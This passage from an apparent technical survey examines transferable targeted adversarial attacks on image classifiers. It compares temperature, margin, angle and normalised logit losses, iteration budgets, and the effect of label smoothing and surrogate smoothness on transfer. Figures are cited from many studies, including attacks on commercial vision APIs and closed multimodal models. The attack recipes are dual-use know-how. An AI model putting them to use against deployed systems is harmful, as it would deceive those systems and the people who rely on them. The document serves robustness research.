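T = 5 beats the logit loss on VGG-16, a close relative of the surrogate, but loses to it on DenseNet-121. An attacker who tunes T on a close relative could therefore choose a value that is too low for other victim models.

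The choice of images seems to matter less. Weng and colleagues repeated the transfer test from ResNet-50 on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 ImageNet validation images, using the second most likely class as the target. T = 5 worked best on both victims at every sample size. An attacker with several networks could therefore use one as a stand-in victim and tune T on a modest number of images.

Without a stand-in, a temperature between 10 and 20 is safer than 5, because too low a temperature can lose most of the successes, while too high a temperature loses at most the small advantage over the logit loss. With ResNet-50 as the source model, T = 10 comes within a point of the best result on both victims in the main table. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, it is 2.8 points below the best.

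### Setting the temperature from the margin

Margin-based calibration avoids a fixed T. At every step, it divides the logits by the gap between the two largest:

ẑ_i = z_i / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎)

Once the target has the highest logit, dividing the logits by its margin over the strongest competitor makes its lead exactly 1. Its probability therefore stays below 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, however large the original margin becomes. In effect, the margin is a temperature that rises during the attack, so at an original margin of 50 the loss is already close to the logit loss. Yu and Xu later used the same rescaling to reduce rounding errors.

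This suits VGG-16, which works best at high temperatures. Margin-based calibration reached 14.5% from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the same as the best fixed temperature. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 it reached 76.5%, slightly below T = 5. Weng and colleagues recommend margin-based calibration when the attacker wants a single method for all surrogates.

However, it did badly on targets to which the surrogate assigned low probability. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that transferred successfully from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, by the target's original rank among the surrogate's predictions.

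| Target's rank | Cross-entropy | Logit | T = 5 | T = 10 | Margin | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 77.4 | 83.7 | 91.3 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| 10th | 58.6 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 81.7 | 89.1 |
| 200th | 26.9 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 61.3 | 80.3 |
| 500th | 23.7 | 71.5 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
| 800th | 16.7 | 64.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 43.1 | 76.1 |
| 1,000th | 7.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 23.0 | 66.3 |

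A possible cause is the start of the attack, when the top two logits both belong to other classes. If these logits are 10.1 and 10.0, the attack divides by their difference, 0.1. This multiplies every logit by ten, so softmax gives nearly all the probability to those two classes. This phase probably lasts longer when the target starts far down the ranking.

The size of the failure is uncertain, though, because these figures do not fit the main experiment. The main experiment assigns its targets at random, so their typical rank is around 500 and its results should be close to those at rank 500. The logit loss does score about the same, 71.5% at rank 500 and 71.8% in the main experiment. But margin-based calibration scores 51.6% at rank 500 and 76.5% in the main experiment, and cross-entropy scores 23.7% and 42.7%. An unreported difference in the set-up may have hurt these two losses in particular.

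### The angle-based loss

The third variant has no softmax. It maximises the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the target's weight vector:

L_angle = −(W_t · φ) / (‖W_t‖ · ‖φ‖)

For a given target, ‖W_t‖ is constant, so dividing by it makes no difference to a sign-based attack. The important change from the logit loss is dividing by the length of the features, ‖φ‖, because the attack can then no longer lower the loss by scaling up all the features and has to turn them toward the target's weight vector.

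This worked about as well as T = 5 on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and best of all for the least likely targets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it almost never succeeded. Weng and colleagues do not explain this failure, but Po+Trip, which also ignores the overall scale of the logits, fails with VGG-16 too. A loss that depends on the relative sizes of the logits can improve when the attack suppresses unrelated features, even if the attack adds few features of the target. Perhaps images made on VGG-16 transfer only when the loss rewards a large target logit in absolute terms.

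Combining T = 5 with the angle-based loss gave the highest success rate, 82.4%, for transfers from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The improvement was larger with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate.

| Surrogate → victim | T = 5 | Angle | T = 5 and angle | T = 20 and angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 66.1 | 65.2 | 72.2 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
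| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The combination also helped with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, where it reached 72.6% on DenseNet-121, compared with 61.8% for T = 5 combined with margin-based calibration. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, it reached 3.7%, compared with 16.8%. This pattern depends on the surrogate's architecture, which attackers know, so they can act on it.

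If the attack adds the two losses together, the gradient's size matters again because it sets the balance between them. At T = 5, the cross-entropy gradient can shrink as the margin grows, so the angle-based loss mostly determines the update. At T = 20 it shrinks much later, which would account for the recovery on VGG-16. Combining temperature with margin-based calibration helped little on any surrogate, presumably because both already move the attack in nearly the same direction.

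### Ensembles and trained generators

The gradient's size does matter when an attack sums losses from several surrogates, and a higher temperature keeps surrogates with large margins contributing to the summed gradient. Weng and colleagues built adversarial images on three of their four networks at a time and tested them on the fourth. Both T = 5 and margin-based calibration outperformed the logit loss.

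Gradient size also matters in training a generator, a network that learns to produce perturbations for any photograph. Each training step adds up gradients from many images, so under ordinary cross-entropy, images that already fool the surrogate soon stop influencing the generator. Weng and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss in Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), an earlier method that makes the surrogate's output on altered images resemble its output on real images of the target class, while keeping the rest of its training set-up. They trained on 50,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and measured success for each of ten target classes on 49,950 validation images.

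| Loss | Average, surrogate included | Average on the four victims |
|---|---|---|
| TTP's own loss | 83.1 | 79.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| T = 5 | 92.0 | 90.2 |
| Margin | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| Angle | 94.7 | 93.6 |

The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, on which every loss succeeded at least 97% of the time. Without it, the gain from raising T to 5 grows from 11.8 to 14.2 points. Unlike TTP's own loss, the loss with T = 5 needs no real images of the target class. When Weng and colleagues trained the generator on paintings instead of photographs, T = 5 still averaged 89.7%, compared with 81.3% for TTP.

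These rates are much higher than those for images optimised one at a time, but they are not directly comparable, because the generator learns from a large dataset and has only ten targets, while the usual test assigns targets from across ImageNet.

### Normalised logit calibration

Weng, Luo and Li (2024) revisited the problem that each surrogate seemed to need its own temperature. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration and Truncated Feature Mixing*, they measured the logits on the 1,000 test images. The highest logit's lead over the mean varied widely between images, but in much the same way on every network. The standard deviation σ of the logits differed between networks. A fixed temperature doesn't adjust for either kind of variation.

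They first tried dividing the logits by σ times a constant. This beat the logit loss but not the earlier calibrations. Their explanation is that σ grows with the target's logit during the attack and makes the probabilities too even. They then included the lead as well:

C = (z₍₁₎ − z̄) / (σ · c),  ẑ_i = z_i / C

The attack applies ordinary cross-entropy to the new logits ẑ, and the paper calls the result normalised cross-entropy (NCE). It also calls the constant c a temperature, but c has the opposite effect from T, because a larger c makes the divisor smaller and the probabilities sharper. If the target's lead is 60, σ is 3 and c is 2, the attack divides the logits by 10, which is in the range where fixed temperatures work well. After the division, the target's logit is always σ · c above the mean.

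C also grows during the attack when it includes the lead, so excessive smoothing can't fully explain why σ alone did worse. The formula also does not fully correct for differences between networks. Doubling every logit doubles both the lead and σ, which leaves C unchanged, so the logits that enter softmax are still twice as large.

Weng, Luo and Li compared the calibrations using a stronger form of diverse inputs that restores each image to its original size. The table gives the average targeted success rate, in percent, over sixteen networks, including the surrogate. The robust ResNet-50 was trained to resist small perturbations.

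| Surrogate | Logit | T = 5 | T = 10 | Margin | σ alone | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 36.3 | 37.8 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 55.7 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 60.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 26.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

NCE beats the best fixed temperature on three surrogates, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The paper also reports what appears to be the same NCE attack in a second comparison, with slightly different results of 59.6% on the robust ResNet-50 and 25.3% on DenseNet-121. The DenseNet-121 figure is below the result for T = 5, so a lead of under a point on this test means little.

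The advantage over the logit loss is clearer. When added to clean feature mixup, NCE raised average success by 4.2 points on ResNet-50 and 4.3 on DenseNet-121, but only 0.1 on Inception-v3. It lowered success slightly on all four surrogates when the attack also averaged gradients over copies of the image with scaled-down pixel values. Weng, Luo and Li suggest that the scaling disturbs the size of the features. They did not test a fixed temperature in these combinations, and it might have produced much of the same gain.

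NCE's constant c still has to be chosen, although results are somewhat less sensitive to it than to the setting it replaces. With the paper's own version of feature mixing added, raising c from 2 to 5 increased average success on ten convolutional networks from 85.1% to 88.0% for the robust ResNet-50, but lowered it from 74.8% to 73.3% for DenseNet-121.

### Tests since 2024

Later comparisons by other researchers found little difference between calibration and the logit loss. *Everywhere Attack* tested an attack that it labels "Margin" but describes as dividing by a temperature. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack averaged 39.9% on four victims after 200 iterations, and the logit loss averaged 38.6%. The averages were 24.4% and 24.2% with DenseNet-121, and 6.8% and 7.7% with VGG-16.

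In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Weng and colleagues' attack averaged 11.0% on the twelve victims and the logit loss averaged 11.2%. The benchmark describes all three variants of the attack but does not specify which one it tested, so these similar averages do not show that T = 5 in particular has no advantage. Nobody appears to have repeated the temperature sweep on newer networks.

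Results were similar on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, where Weng and colleagues submitted 100 images built using four networks together. The logit loss hit the target 16 times, T = 5 hit it 15 times and margin-based calibration 12 times. With so few images, these differences could easily be due to chance. On four defended versions of ResNet-50, however, T = 5 beat the logit loss by 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points. In transfers between two vision transformers, no loss had a success rate above 2.2%.

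Attack designers have not generally adopted dividing the logits by a temperature. For example, *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) builds on the plain logit loss and describes that framework as the most effective for targeted transfer.

Recent work has also studied temperature during network training, where its effects are quite different. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) trained surrogates by distillation and found that raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 made adversarial images crafted on them transfer worse. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that networks trained at high temperatures resisted a standard untargeted attack but remained vulnerable to targeted ones. Both temperatures change the network's weights, whereas an attacker who divides the logits of a trained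 surrogate changes only the loss.

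## How many iterations an attack needs

Untargeted transfer attacks usually run for about 10 steps, while targeted attacks now run for 300 or more. Early papers on targeted attacks used 20 steps or fewer. This affected which loss looked best, because a loss or temperature that leads after 20 steps can trail after 300.

### Why targeted attacks take longer

At the usual settings, an attack can reach the perturbation bound in eight steps. An untargeted attack needs little more than that, because the boundary around the correct class is in nearly the same place on different networks. Zhao and colleagues plotted success against the number of steps and found that untargeted attacks converged quickly, while targeted attacks needed far more steps.

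A targeted attack must use a limited perturbation to create features that other networks recognise as the target class. After the first few steps, the attack mostly rearranges the perturbation instead of enlarging it, which helps only if later gradients contain new information. Random transformations probably provide this information, because directions that suit only one resized and padded copy of the image tend to cancel out over many steps.

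An early experiment supports this explanation. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, described their winning entries in a contest that followed the 2017 competition. They first ran the 2017 winner's momentum attack for 1,000 steps on a group of surrogates. NASNet, a network outside the group, assigned the target label to only 0.52% of the images. They then added random resizing and padding at every step, with these targeted success rates in percent:

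| Steps | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 (surrogate) | NASNet (victim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.5 | 17.9 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 97.4 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 500 | 100 | 82.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91.7 | 71.5 |

The randomised attack was slower even on its own surrogates, but it kept improving on the victim long after the success rate on Inception-v3 had reached 100%. These rates are not comparable with those from the usual test, because the attack used several surrogates and the contest allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32, twice the usual bound.

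The pattern is similar with a single surrogate and the logit loss. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports transfers from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 with 10 to 400 steps. With momentum alone, the success rate never exceeded 0.2%. With diverse inputs, it rose from 0.2% at 10 steps to 1.7% at 200 and then plateaued. At each step, the paper's method adds a small perturbation that works against the attack. This method combined with diverse inputs reached 3.8% at 100 steps, 6.6% at 200 and 7.9% at 400. How long an attack keeps improving therefore depends on its other components as well as its loss.

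Some untargeted attacks are also run for more than 10 steps. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) limits momentum-based untargeted attacks to 10 steps because longer runs make them worse, but runs attacks without momentum for 200. It uses a perturbation bound of only 4 and argues that stopping too early would underestimate many of these attacks.

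### Why early papers used 20 steps or fewer

The 2017 competition gave each entry 500 seconds to process 100 images on one graphics card. The winning targeted attack computed gradients on five networks at every step, which left time for 20 steps. The 2018 competition allowed one second per image on a faster card, and Sharma and colleagues had time for only 10 steps.

Researchers kept budgets of this size even when no time limit applied. Zhao and colleagues find this understandable, since work on untargeted attacks had done the same. Longer runs would also have looked pointless at first, because early targeted transfer attacks relied on momentum alone, and such attacks barely transfer even after 1,000 steps.

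A better gradient can partly compensate for fewer iterations. In 10-step attacks, Sharma and colleagues raised the success rate on NASNet from 0.12% to 29.6% by blurring the gradient. Adding random resizing raised it to 45.9%, slightly more than resizing alone achieved in 100 steps. They could not explain why blurring helped so much. Zhao and colleagues later found that translation invariance, which also blurs the gradient, made little difference on its own. The earlier result may depend on the larger perturbation bound Sharma and colleagues used, or on the adversarially trained networks among their surrogates.

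### How the budget changes the ranking of losses

Zhao and colleagues recorded success at 20, 100 and 300 steps. These three pairings show how differently the losses respond to a longer run, with success rates in percent:

| Surrogate → victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| | Po+Trip | 26.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
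| | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 13.1 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| | Po+Trip | 10.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| | Logit | 17.2 | 39.7 | 43.7 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| | Po+Trip | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | Logit | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

When attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the three losses are within 2.6 points of each other after 20 steps, but the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 29.9 points after 300. A comparison at 20 steps would therefore miss most of the difference between losses. Po+Trip makes nearly all its progress in the first 100 steps, while the logit loss gains another 9.2 points after that.

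With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the logit loss trails Po+Trip by three images out of 1,000 at 100 steps and leads at 300. The gap at 100 steps is so small that it is weak evidence of a real reversal.

A clearer reversal occurs when the attack uses several surrogates and the victim has a similar architecture to some of them. Zhao and colleagues call this the easy ensemble scenario. They held out each of six Inception and ResNet networks in turn as the victim. These are the average success rates in percent:

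| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6 | 87.7 |
| Po+Trip | 56.8 | 84.4 |
| Logit | 57.8 | 88.1 |

Po+Trip beats cross-entropy on all six victims at 20 steps and loses to it on all six at 100. The original paper on Po+Trip used the same kind of ensemble and 20 steps, so at least part of the advantage it reported was probably faster early progress, which a longer run would have erased.

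A larger budget can also favour Po+Trip over cross-entropy. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the two are level at 20 steps, but Po+Trip is about 12 points ahead at 300. Long runs can also make losses hard to compare. With the ensemble, cross-entropy and the logit loss are within half a point of each other at 100 steps because both succeed on most images. In Zhao and colleagues' harder test, with surrogates unlike the victim, the logit loss was far ahead.

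### The best temperature depends on the budget

Weng and colleagues reported their temperature experiments at the same three budgets. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the targeted success rates in percent were:

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| T = 2 | 34.2 | 62.8 | 67.7 |
| T = 5 | 33.3 | 69.9 | 77.8 |
| T = 100 | 30.0 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| Angle | 38.9 | 72.5 | 77.2 |
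| T = 5 and angle | 34.5 | 74.3 | 82.4 |

T = 2 is slightly ahead of T = 5 at 20 steps and ten points behind at 300. Of the six pairings with ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, T = 2 leads in only two at 20 steps, and T = 5 leads in all six at 300. A test at 20 steps would therefore greatly understate how much the choice between these temperatures matters in a long run.

The best temperature also rises with the number of steps when DenseNet-121 is the surrogate and ResNet-50 is the victim. T = 5 does better than T = 10 at 20 steps (19.3% vs. 17.9%), the two are almost equal at 100, and T = 10 does better at 300 (49.3% vs. 47.5%). With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the angle-based loss improves fastest at first, but combining it with T = 5 works better by 100 steps.

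One possible explanation is based on Weng and colleagues' expectation that the logit margin levels off at a value proportional to T. This value is lower at T = 2, but a short attack may end before that matters. A similar possible explanation involves the gradient's direction. As the logits spread out, a low temperature concentrates the attack on a few strong competitors sooner than a high one does.

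The effect of the smoothing parameter s probably depends on the iteration budget too. This is an inference from the formulas and the temperature results. With s = 0.1, the attack could start to push the target's logit back down within the first few steps, but a 20-step attack would run for far fewer steps after that point than a 300-step attack. A short test would therefore tend to understate the harm from positive smoothing.

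For negative s, a short test might instead exaggerate the differences between values, because mildly and strongly negative values start in different directions and converge only later. A fixed low temperature doesn't converge late in this way, so a mildly negative s may not have the ten-point penalty that T = 2 does. A value of s chosen at 20 steps would need to be tested again at 300.

### When to stop

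Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and recommend running an attack until its success rate levels off. They note that papers usually run untargeted attacks for 10 steps but have no real standard for targeted ones. They took 40 steps as the reference point because an early momentum attack had used that number. When they ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 for 100 steps, most were still improving after step 40.

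They also argue that researchers should compare attacks at equal running time, because an attacker wants the highest success rate for the available time or money, however many steps that takes. They gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images. Momentum with diverse inputs did slightly worse than SMI, a method that uses spatial patterns in the gradient, when both ran for the same number of steps. But it was nearly twice as fast per step, so it did better at equal time. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% in less time than Admix, which mixes in images from other classes, needed for 40 steps.

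Running time depends on hardware and code, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge. In 2025, Su and colleagues instead gave every method the same number of forward and backward passes through the network at each step. This is easier to reproduce, but it doesn't count any other computation a method does.

An attacker cannot follow the advice to wait for a plateau directly, because success on the victim is invisible until the attack is over. Suya and colleagues looked for a substitute on the surrogate and found none that worked:

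- Success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the victim was still low. Stopping there would lose most of the benefit of a long run.
- The surrogate's loss was a better guide in one targeted test but still kept falling after success on the victim had stalled. In an untargeted test on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked at around ten steps while the surrogate's loss kept changing until the end of the run.

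A better stopping signal is left to future research. An attacker with several networks could hold one out and track the attack's success rate on it, as when choosing a temperature. This would at least measure transfer, but the success rate could peak at different iterations on the held-out network and the real victim.

### Step size and computing cost

The effect of extra steps depends on how the attack sets its step size. The original iterative method, as Weng and colleagues describe it, uses α = ε/N, which guarantees that the image stays within the bound. With ε = 16 and N = 300 steps, α is about 0.053, and a pixel value reaches its limit only if every step moves it the same way. With a fixed α of 2, the 300 steps add up to 600, so the attack can undo early changes to a pixel many times and still reach the limit.

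Most recent targeted attacks fix the step size α at 2. When Zhao and colleagues varied it, none of the three losses was very sensitive to the change. Larger steps helped slightly, and the logit loss performed best at every step size, so step size does not explain the differences between losses in their experiments.

Most attackers have enough computing power for a long run. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps in about three seconds per image, processing 20 images at a time on a Tesla P100, the type of card used in the 2018 contest. At that speed, the full set of 1,000 images takes about 50 minutes. They argue that it makes little sense to artificially limit a realistic attacker's computing power, particularly since several defences that had looked strong failed once attackers ran more iterations.

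Attacks have continued to use more computation. Su and colleagues use 1,000 steps by default, with five passes per step in their main experiments, for a total of 5,000 passes per image. With their method and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, going from 300 steps with one pass each to 500 steps with five passes each raised average success by 15.9%. This change takes more than eight times as much computation, and the gain combines the effects of longer runs and better-averaged gradients.

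### When more steps do not help

Extra steps can also fit the image more closely to the surrogate. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that the basic iterative attack transferred less well as the number of steps increased. Momentum reduced the problem, but a long enough run still lowered success. The paper tested models that combine sound and video, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

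Attacks on image classifiers show signs of a similar decline, even with the logit loss. In the 2022 tests of transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, an attack that averages gradients over copies of the image with scaled-down pixel values succeeded on 2.6% of images at 100 steps and 1.8% at 400. The constant gradient of the logit loss therefore does not guarantee that more steps will improve success on the victim model.

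Longer runs also stopped helping against commercial multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked six models from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, using 100 pairs of source and target images for each. Mean success changed as follows:

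| Steps | Mean success (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5 |
| 300 | 85.5 |
| 400 | 82.5 |
| 500 | 84.5 |

Success rose on all six victim models between 100 and 300 steps, then fell on all six at 400. At 500 steps, it was higher than at 300 on two models, unchanged on one and lower on three, so no single number of steps was best for every model.

The evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for a decline. Across the six models, three percentage points amount to 18 of 600 trials, and the trials are not fully independent if the models all received the same images. Jia and colleagues sensibly kept 300 steps as their default, since longer runs require more computation without a consistent benefit.

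Their loss also differs from those in the usual ImageNet test. It uses several openly available image encoders to compare the features of the altered image with those of a target image, for the whole image and for groups of smaller patches. It uses no class labels, so the shrinking softmax gradient of cross-entropy cannot explain this plateau. Success is also measured differently. A language model compares the victim's descriptions of the altered and target images, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 counts as a success.

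More computation also cannot make up for a weak attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Su and colleagues ran every method for 1,000 steps of five passes each and tested the images on six transformer-based victims. Diverse inputs, combined with momentum, translation invariance and the logit loss, had an average success rate of only 2.3%. Clean feature mixup averaged 32.2% and its successor, feature tuning mixup, 33.3%. Su and colleagues' own method, which deletes weights at random, averaged 45.0%.

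## Label smoothing in the training of surrogate and victim models

The surrogate's training can affect transfer as much as the attacker's choice of loss. Many developers train image classifiers on smoothed labels. This differs from smoothing the target label in the attack's loss because it changes the network's weights, and an attacker can then apply any loss to the trained network. Adversarial images made on a surrogate trained this way transfer much less often. A victim trained this way can look robust to attacks that use its own gradients but still misclassify adversarial images made on a network trained without label smoothing.

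### What smoothed labels do to the logits

Training on smoothed labels caps the correct class's logit margin at m*, the same value at which a smoothed target label caps the target's margin in an attack. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* lists the approximate range of logits in CIFAR-10 networks trained with different values of s. The formula for m* predicts the width of that range well:

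| s | Predicted margin, K = 10 | Measured range of logits | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

Even s = 0.1 shrinks the range of the logits to about a quarter. If that were the only effect of training with smoothed labels, a cross-entropy attack on the smoothed network would behave like an attack on an ordinary network at a temperature of about 4, and would probably transfer better. In practice the attack transfers worse, so smoothing must also change how the logits respond to the pixels.

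Label smoothing also changes the features a network learns. In face-recognition networks, *Be Careful What You Smooth For* found that positive smoothing packed images of the same person closer together in the second-to-last layer and moved different people further apart. A smoothed label gives every wrong class the same weight, which encourages the network to ignore which wrong classes resemble the right one. A targeted attack may need that information because it has to find features that lead from one class to another.

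### Smoothed surrogates

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of label-smoothed surrogates in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, using both targeted and untargeted attacks. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They smoothed labels by giving the correct class 1 − p and dividing p among the other classes. Their weakest and strongest settings, p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, correspond to s ≈ 0.11 and s ≈ 0.56.

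They compared smoothing with three other ways of altering the training data. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Cutout hides part of the image but leaves the label unchanged. The table shows targeted success rates in percent at a perturbation bound of 16, averaged over four victims and three training runs. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with a cross-entropy loss. PGD is an iterative method like I-FGSM.

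| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 18.1 | 4.1 |
| Label smoothing, strongest | 21.6 | 2.7 |
| Mixup, weakest | 34.7 | 14.7 |
| Mixup, strongest | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| CutMix, weakest | 19.6 | 6.1 |
| CutMix, strongest | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Cutout, weakest | 60.6 | 32.2 |
| Cutout, strongest | 33.6 | 28.5 |

Even the weakest label smoothing eliminated more than two thirds of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and nearly nine tenths on ImageNette. The three methods that soften labels reduced attack success far more than Cutout did, at least at their weakest settings. Poor accuracy does not explain this, since the smoothed surrogates on ImageNette had test accuracies of 97.5% and 98.0%, slightly higher than the ordinary surrogates' 96.7%.

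Untargeted attacks suffered less. With the weakest smoothing, average success fell from 93.8% to 65.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.1% to 26.5% on ImageNette.

Part of the drop in success on CIFAR-10 may come from the attack rather than the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including one that uses no gradients. At the same bound, average success on CIFAR-10 was 84.9% with ordinary surrogates and 79.3% with the weakest smoothing, a much smaller gap than with PGD. The smoothed surrogates had evidently learned transferable features that PGD exploited poorly. But on ImageNette, AutoAttack's success still fell from 60.3% to 24.0%, so a better attack does not always close the gap.

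The effect was weaker on commercial services. At a bound of 16, smoothing the surrogate's labels lowered targeted success from 6.4% to 2.0% on Alibaba Cloud and from 16.6% to 14.4% on Baidu Cloud. It made almost no difference on Amazon's Rekognition (from 23.8% to 23.0%).

These results suggest another explanation for why Inception-v3 is a poor surrogate. Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing while developing this architecture, so researchers who use the original weights are attacking a label-smoothed network. Zhao and colleagues attributed the poor transfer to its lack of skip connections. Both explanations can be true, and smoothing cannot be the only cause of poor transfer, since VGG-16 is also a poor surrogate. Training ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 with and without smoothing, then repeating the usual ImageNet test, would separate the two effects.

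The same concern applies to newer weights, because modern training recipes often combine label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, and this may be one reason why the logit loss did so much worse in their 2026 benchmark than in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

### Surrogate smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain their results through two properties of the surrogate. Smoothness here has nothing to do with labels. It describes how little the loss gradient changes as the image moves, and they measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. A smaller eigenvalue means a smoother network. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the victim's loss gradients on the same clean image:

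G = (∇J_surrogate · ∇J_victim) / (‖∇J_surrogate‖ ‖∇J_victim‖)

An attack needs a smooth surrogate whose gradients are similar to the victim's. Similar gradients mean that the first step on the surrogate also raises the victim's loss, and smoothness keeps that direction useful for longer as the image moves away from its starting point.

The argument starts from a lower bound on the probability P that an untargeted attack transfers. Suppose the attack always fools the surrogate, both networks classify every clean image correctly and a small term for the victim is zero. The bound in their proof then simplifies to

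P ≥ c/r − √(2 − 2G_min)

where r is the perturbation's Euclidean length, G_min is the lowest similarity on any image, and c is a quantity that rises as the surrogate becomes smoother. If the attack always succeeds on the surrogate, c cannot exceed r, so the bound is positive only when G_min is above 0.5. Between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16, the average similarity was only 0.141. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for these networks, though it does suggest what to measure.

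The measurements support the explanation better than the theorem does. Across all the surrogates, smoothness and similarity together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variance in attack success on CIFAR-10, depending on the victim and the bound, and for 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Similarity was usually the better predictor. On CIFAR-10, smoothness became more important as the bound grew. With ResNet-50 as the victim, the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 at a bound of 4 to 0.75 at 16, while similarity's fell from 0.91 to 0.76, as one would expect, since a larger perturbation takes the image further from the point where similarity was measured.

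Label smoothing made the models smoother on both datasets, and stronger label smoothing made them smoother still. But it cut the gradient similarity between ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.047. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the training data, since a network trained on different labels learns different gradients. Mixup fits this explanation, because a mixup surrogate had a similarity of 0.035 with an ordinary victim but 0.160 with a mixup victim. However, two networks trained with the same label smoothing had a similarity of only 0.022, which fits the explanation poorly. Label smoothing seems to make gradients on clean images less informative in general, rather than tuning them to one type of victim.

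### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labeled adversarial images, can produce much better surrogates if the perturbations are small. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* had already shown this for targeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain why the benefit disappears when the perturbations are larger.

Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a distance r of each training image. This worst loss equals the loss on the clean image plus the largest increase within that distance. Close to a minimum of the loss, the increase is about σr²/2, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Training therefore penalises curvature, and more strongly for larger r. In experiments, as r increased, smoothness improved rapidly and then levelled off, gradient similarity kept declining, and transfer rose and then fell.

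Other methods improve smoothness without altering the images or labels. Input Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty on how strongly the logits respond to the pixels. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low training loss. These are average targeted success rates at a bound of 16, in the same test as before:

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
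|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| Adversarial | 78.2 | 89.1 |
| Input Jacobian regularisation | 90.6 | 84.0 |
| SAM | 94.0 | 68.6 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 98.6 | 88.8 |

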